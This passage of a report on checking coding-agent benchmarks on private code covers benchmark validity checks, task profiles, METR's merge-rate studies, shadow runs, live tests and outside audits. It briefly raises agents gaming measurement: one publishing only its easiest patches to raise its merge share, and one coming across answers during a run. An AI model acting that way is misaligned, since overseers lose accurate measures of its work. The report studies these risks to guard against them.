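| Engineers' patches swapped between tasks | 0 | Difficulty and order |
| Grader reads the agent's account of its work but no code | 90–96 | Difficulty |
| Grader doesn't see the engineers' patch | 90–100 | Difficulty |
| Score depends only on the patch's length | 54–65 | Order |
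| Pass threshold of 10 out of 100 | 98–100 | Difficulty |

The checks caught every fault. They also rejected the genuine grader in the same test, because its 52 tasks were too few to show 5-point differences between similar models. Shahidi and colleagues had expected this and set a more lenient rule in advance. The genuine grader passed under that rule, and the broken ones failed.

They also simulated a benchmark with no real differences between models by shuffling the models' results within each task. Random draws of 96 tasks passed the checks at most 0.22% of the time, or 1.4% if the agent had five attempts. A benchmark is therefore unlikely to pass by luck, although the simulation didn't include the agent's repairs.

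### Why isn't passing the checks enough?

A benchmark can rank models correctly while measuring the wrong thing. The grader that read only the agents' accounts of their work still did so, presumably because better models also write better accounts. It failed only because its pass rates were too high. With a threshold of exactly 94 out of 100, it would have passed both checks without reading any code.

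The checks also miss any fault that lowers all scores about equally, such as a vague task description, and they can't detect a missing requirement. If none of the lift company's tasks tested the rule against installing old firmware, a stronger model could still beat a weaker one by the required margin.

The bigger problem for measuring transfer is that the expected order of models comes partly from public results. GPT-5.4 had led on public tasks but scored below Claude Opus 4.6 on Scale's start-up code. A company that had put GPT-5.4 in the higher tier would have treated that result as a defect in its benchmark and looked for tasks that restored the public order. The checks that Shahidi and colleagues call necessary conditions for a valid benchmark are necessary only if the expected order is right for the company's code.

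Meta has some protection against this. Sonnet 4.6 at least matched Opus 4.6 on the first group's tasks under three different graders and in a check that ran the code, so Meta put the two models in the same tier. The lift company could protect itself further by using only pairs of models that are years apart in ability, since their order is much less likely to reverse on unusual code.

Choosing tasks on which models score differently also makes the tasks less representative. The second group's benchmark now consists of fairly large changes, so it is useful for comparing models but much less so for estimating how often an agent would succeed in everyday work. A company that wants to do both should keep a second, random sample of its changes and never adjust it.

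### Do the tasks resemble the team's work?

Two sets of tasks with the same label can contain very different work. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, a study from September 2026, compared 2,487 tasks from five public benchmarks and analysed 14,922 agent runs. They described each task's known solution in three ways:

- Spread is how widely the edits are distributed across files and directories.
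- Novelty is the number of added lines divided by all added and removed lines, so a change that only adds code scores 1.
- Centrality reflects how much other code depends on the changed files, how often engineers have edited them recently and how complex they are.

Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of the three. For example, FeatBench and FeatureBench both test new features, but FeatBench tasks modify existing functions, whereas FeatureBench removes working code and has the agent put it back. Successful runs tended to involve code that was less spread out and less central.

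Most of the lift company's changes are probably small edits to old files that many other files depend on, so they would score high on centrality and perhaps in the middle on novelty. A benchmark made mostly of new components would match them poorly, even if it were written in C.

Shayanfar and colleagues suggest that a team collect completed changes from the work it plans to delegate, calculate the changes' profile and compare it with the profiles of public benchmarks. The team then tests the exact agent it would use and records failures to start as well as failed tests. Finally, it reads the unusually large or small patches before changing anything. The researchers haven't tried this procedure in a company, and all their tasks were in Python. A similar profile doesn't guarantee similar difficulty, because the profile leaves out unclear requirements and knowledge of the product.

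The profile may be most useful for finding gaps in a company's own benchmark. If a third of the company's real changes touch the door controller but only two of its 100 benchmark tasks do, it can add more door controller tasks. The company should also record the changes it had to leave out because they had no usable request or tests. Otherwise the benchmark may become easier than the real work without anyone noticing.

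### What should count as solved?

A company that relies on tests alone overestimates how much of an agent's work it can use. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, showed this in August 2025 with 18 tasks from two open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 patches by hand and found none that the projects could have merged as they were.

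Only four of the 15 patches had passed the tests. None of those four included adequate tests, and three had missing or poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish such a patch, whereas the original developers took about 1.3 hours for a whole task. The agent had therefore done useful work that a count of mergeable patches would miss. The model is now very old, the sample is tiny and both projects have unusually strict standards, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

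METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a larger follow-up. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models from 2024 and 2025, without knowing whether an AI or a person had written them. After an adjustment for the maintainers' strictness, they would have merged only about half of the patches that passed the tests.

The maintainers also reviewed patches that people had written and the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. A company's own test is worth adjusting for the same baseline, because otherwise the company would blame the agent for all the rejections. If its reviewers accept 34% of the agent's patches and 68% of its engineers' patches, the agent's work is good enough half as often as the engineers' work.

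The models in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a developer would revise a patch after review, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rejection rate for current models may be much lower.

A sensible grading scheme for the lift company would start with fail-to-pass tests and tests of the rules in its threat model. An engineer would then review a random sample of the passing patches, mixed with patches by colleagues, and record how many minutes each one needs to finish. A patch that breaks a safety rule should fail even if someone could repair it quickly.

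### Shadow runs and live tests

In a shadow run, an agent gets each new request at the same time as an engineer, but its patches never reach the product. No model can have trained on the answers, because they don't exist yet. The company also doesn't have to rebuild old versions of its code, and it sees how the agent handles requests that turn out to be impossible or pointless.

The agent is at a disadvantage if the engineer settles details in a conversation that the agent can't see. It may also need the same test device as the engineer. A shadow run can't show whether people would trust the agent, correct it or waste time on its mistakes.

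An organisation can partly measure transfer by releasing the agent gradually. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes how Meta first tried a repair agent on a benchmark, then let it work on 10%, 50% and finally all of the relevant test failures in production. Meta tracked the share of the agent's published patches that engineers approved and merged. An agent can raise that share by publishing only its easiest patches, so Meta also counted the patches published and the patches merged.

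Engineers' responses to an agent's output are useful evidence, but they don't show what the agent missed. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) judged AI review tools on about 500,000 public code changes by whether developers acted on the tools' comments. It compared the results with those from a set of 50 changes in which experts had listed the problems. The two methods ranked 11 tools fairly similarly on precision, the share of comments that were useful (a rank correlation of 0.69), but not once the score also included the share of problems found. A lift company that relied on its engineers' reactions could therefore choose a reviewer that misses most flaws, even if all its comments are correct.

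Only a randomised test can show whether an agent causes people to work better. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a report from Microsoft, describes a new code-suggestion model that solved 82.3% of one set of offline completion tasks, up from 75.9% for its predecessor. But in a live test, users with the new model kept 13% fewer characters of suggested code 30 seconds after accepting it than the control group did. The two comparisons weren't identical, since the live control group also had a separate model for completing code. Still, the offline gain alone would have been a poor basis for releasing the model.

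A live test measures the model together with the software around it. After Microsoft also changed how the editor displayed suggestions, the loss shrank to 3% and was no longer statistically significant. In another test, with the model unchanged, the editor stopped repeating suggestions that users had ignored, and users dismissed 22% fewer suggestions.

Small companies will struggle to run such tests. With 20 engineers in each group, a test can reliably detect an agent's effect only if that effect is nearly as large as the typical difference between engineers. Randomly assigning requests instead of engineers gives a larger sample, but engineers may carry over habits from one kind of request to the other. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) notes that live tests are scarce even at companies that run them routinely, and proposes checking whether offline scores correctly predicted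 past live results. The lift company could keep a simple record of how the two compare each time it changes models.

### How can outsiders check a secret result?

Nobody outside Meta can rerun Benchmark Factory's comparisons, because the tasks contain internal code. Any result on closed code has this problem, and there are three main ways to deal with it.

The easiest option is to publish only scores, as Scale does for SWE-Bench Pro's commercial set. Readers can compare models but can't check the commercial set for broken tests like those in the public set. They also have to trust the publisher's motives. Zhang and colleagues point out that every vendor that publishes a benchmark of code-review tools ranks first on its own benchmark.

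Publishing the method without the scores lets other companies repeat the procedure on their own code. If five manufacturers found similar gaps, that would be better evidence about industrial code than one manufacturer's scores. But readers still couldn't tell whether a particular company had followed its method or chosen fair tasks. Shahidi and colleagues publish both their method and their scores, including those from the broken benchmarks, which is about as much as a company can do without showing anyone its code.

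The strongest option is to admit an outside evaluator under a confidentiality agreement. The evaluator can choose tasks at random, check that the engineers' own patches pass and that an empty patch fails, and rerun some of the models. It can publish the scores and the number of faulty tasks without revealing any code. The company should freeze a dated version of the tasks beforehand, as Irregular does with FrontierCyber. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the tasks, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone later swapped one.

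An audit can still miss problems. *TRUCE* (2024), which proposes ways to test models on private benchmarks, acknowledges that its auditing techniques may not find every fault. An evaluator who doesn't understand how lifts work could approve a test that allows a dangerous door command. The company also usually pays the evaluator and chooses which repositories the evaluator sees.

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five forms of contamination and finds that a private test set deals with only one of them. For example, an agent may still come across the answer during a run, and only whoever publishes the score can report that. Only 13% of the documents examined in the paper stated how much effort had gone into getting good results from the model. A company should publish at least the number of tasks, how it chose them, and the harness, budget and grader it used.

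Unless the company runs the model itself, every test sends some of the tasks to the model's provider, often with enough code to work out the answers. The company can't easily check that the provider deletes this material, so it should replace some of the tasks before each new comparison.
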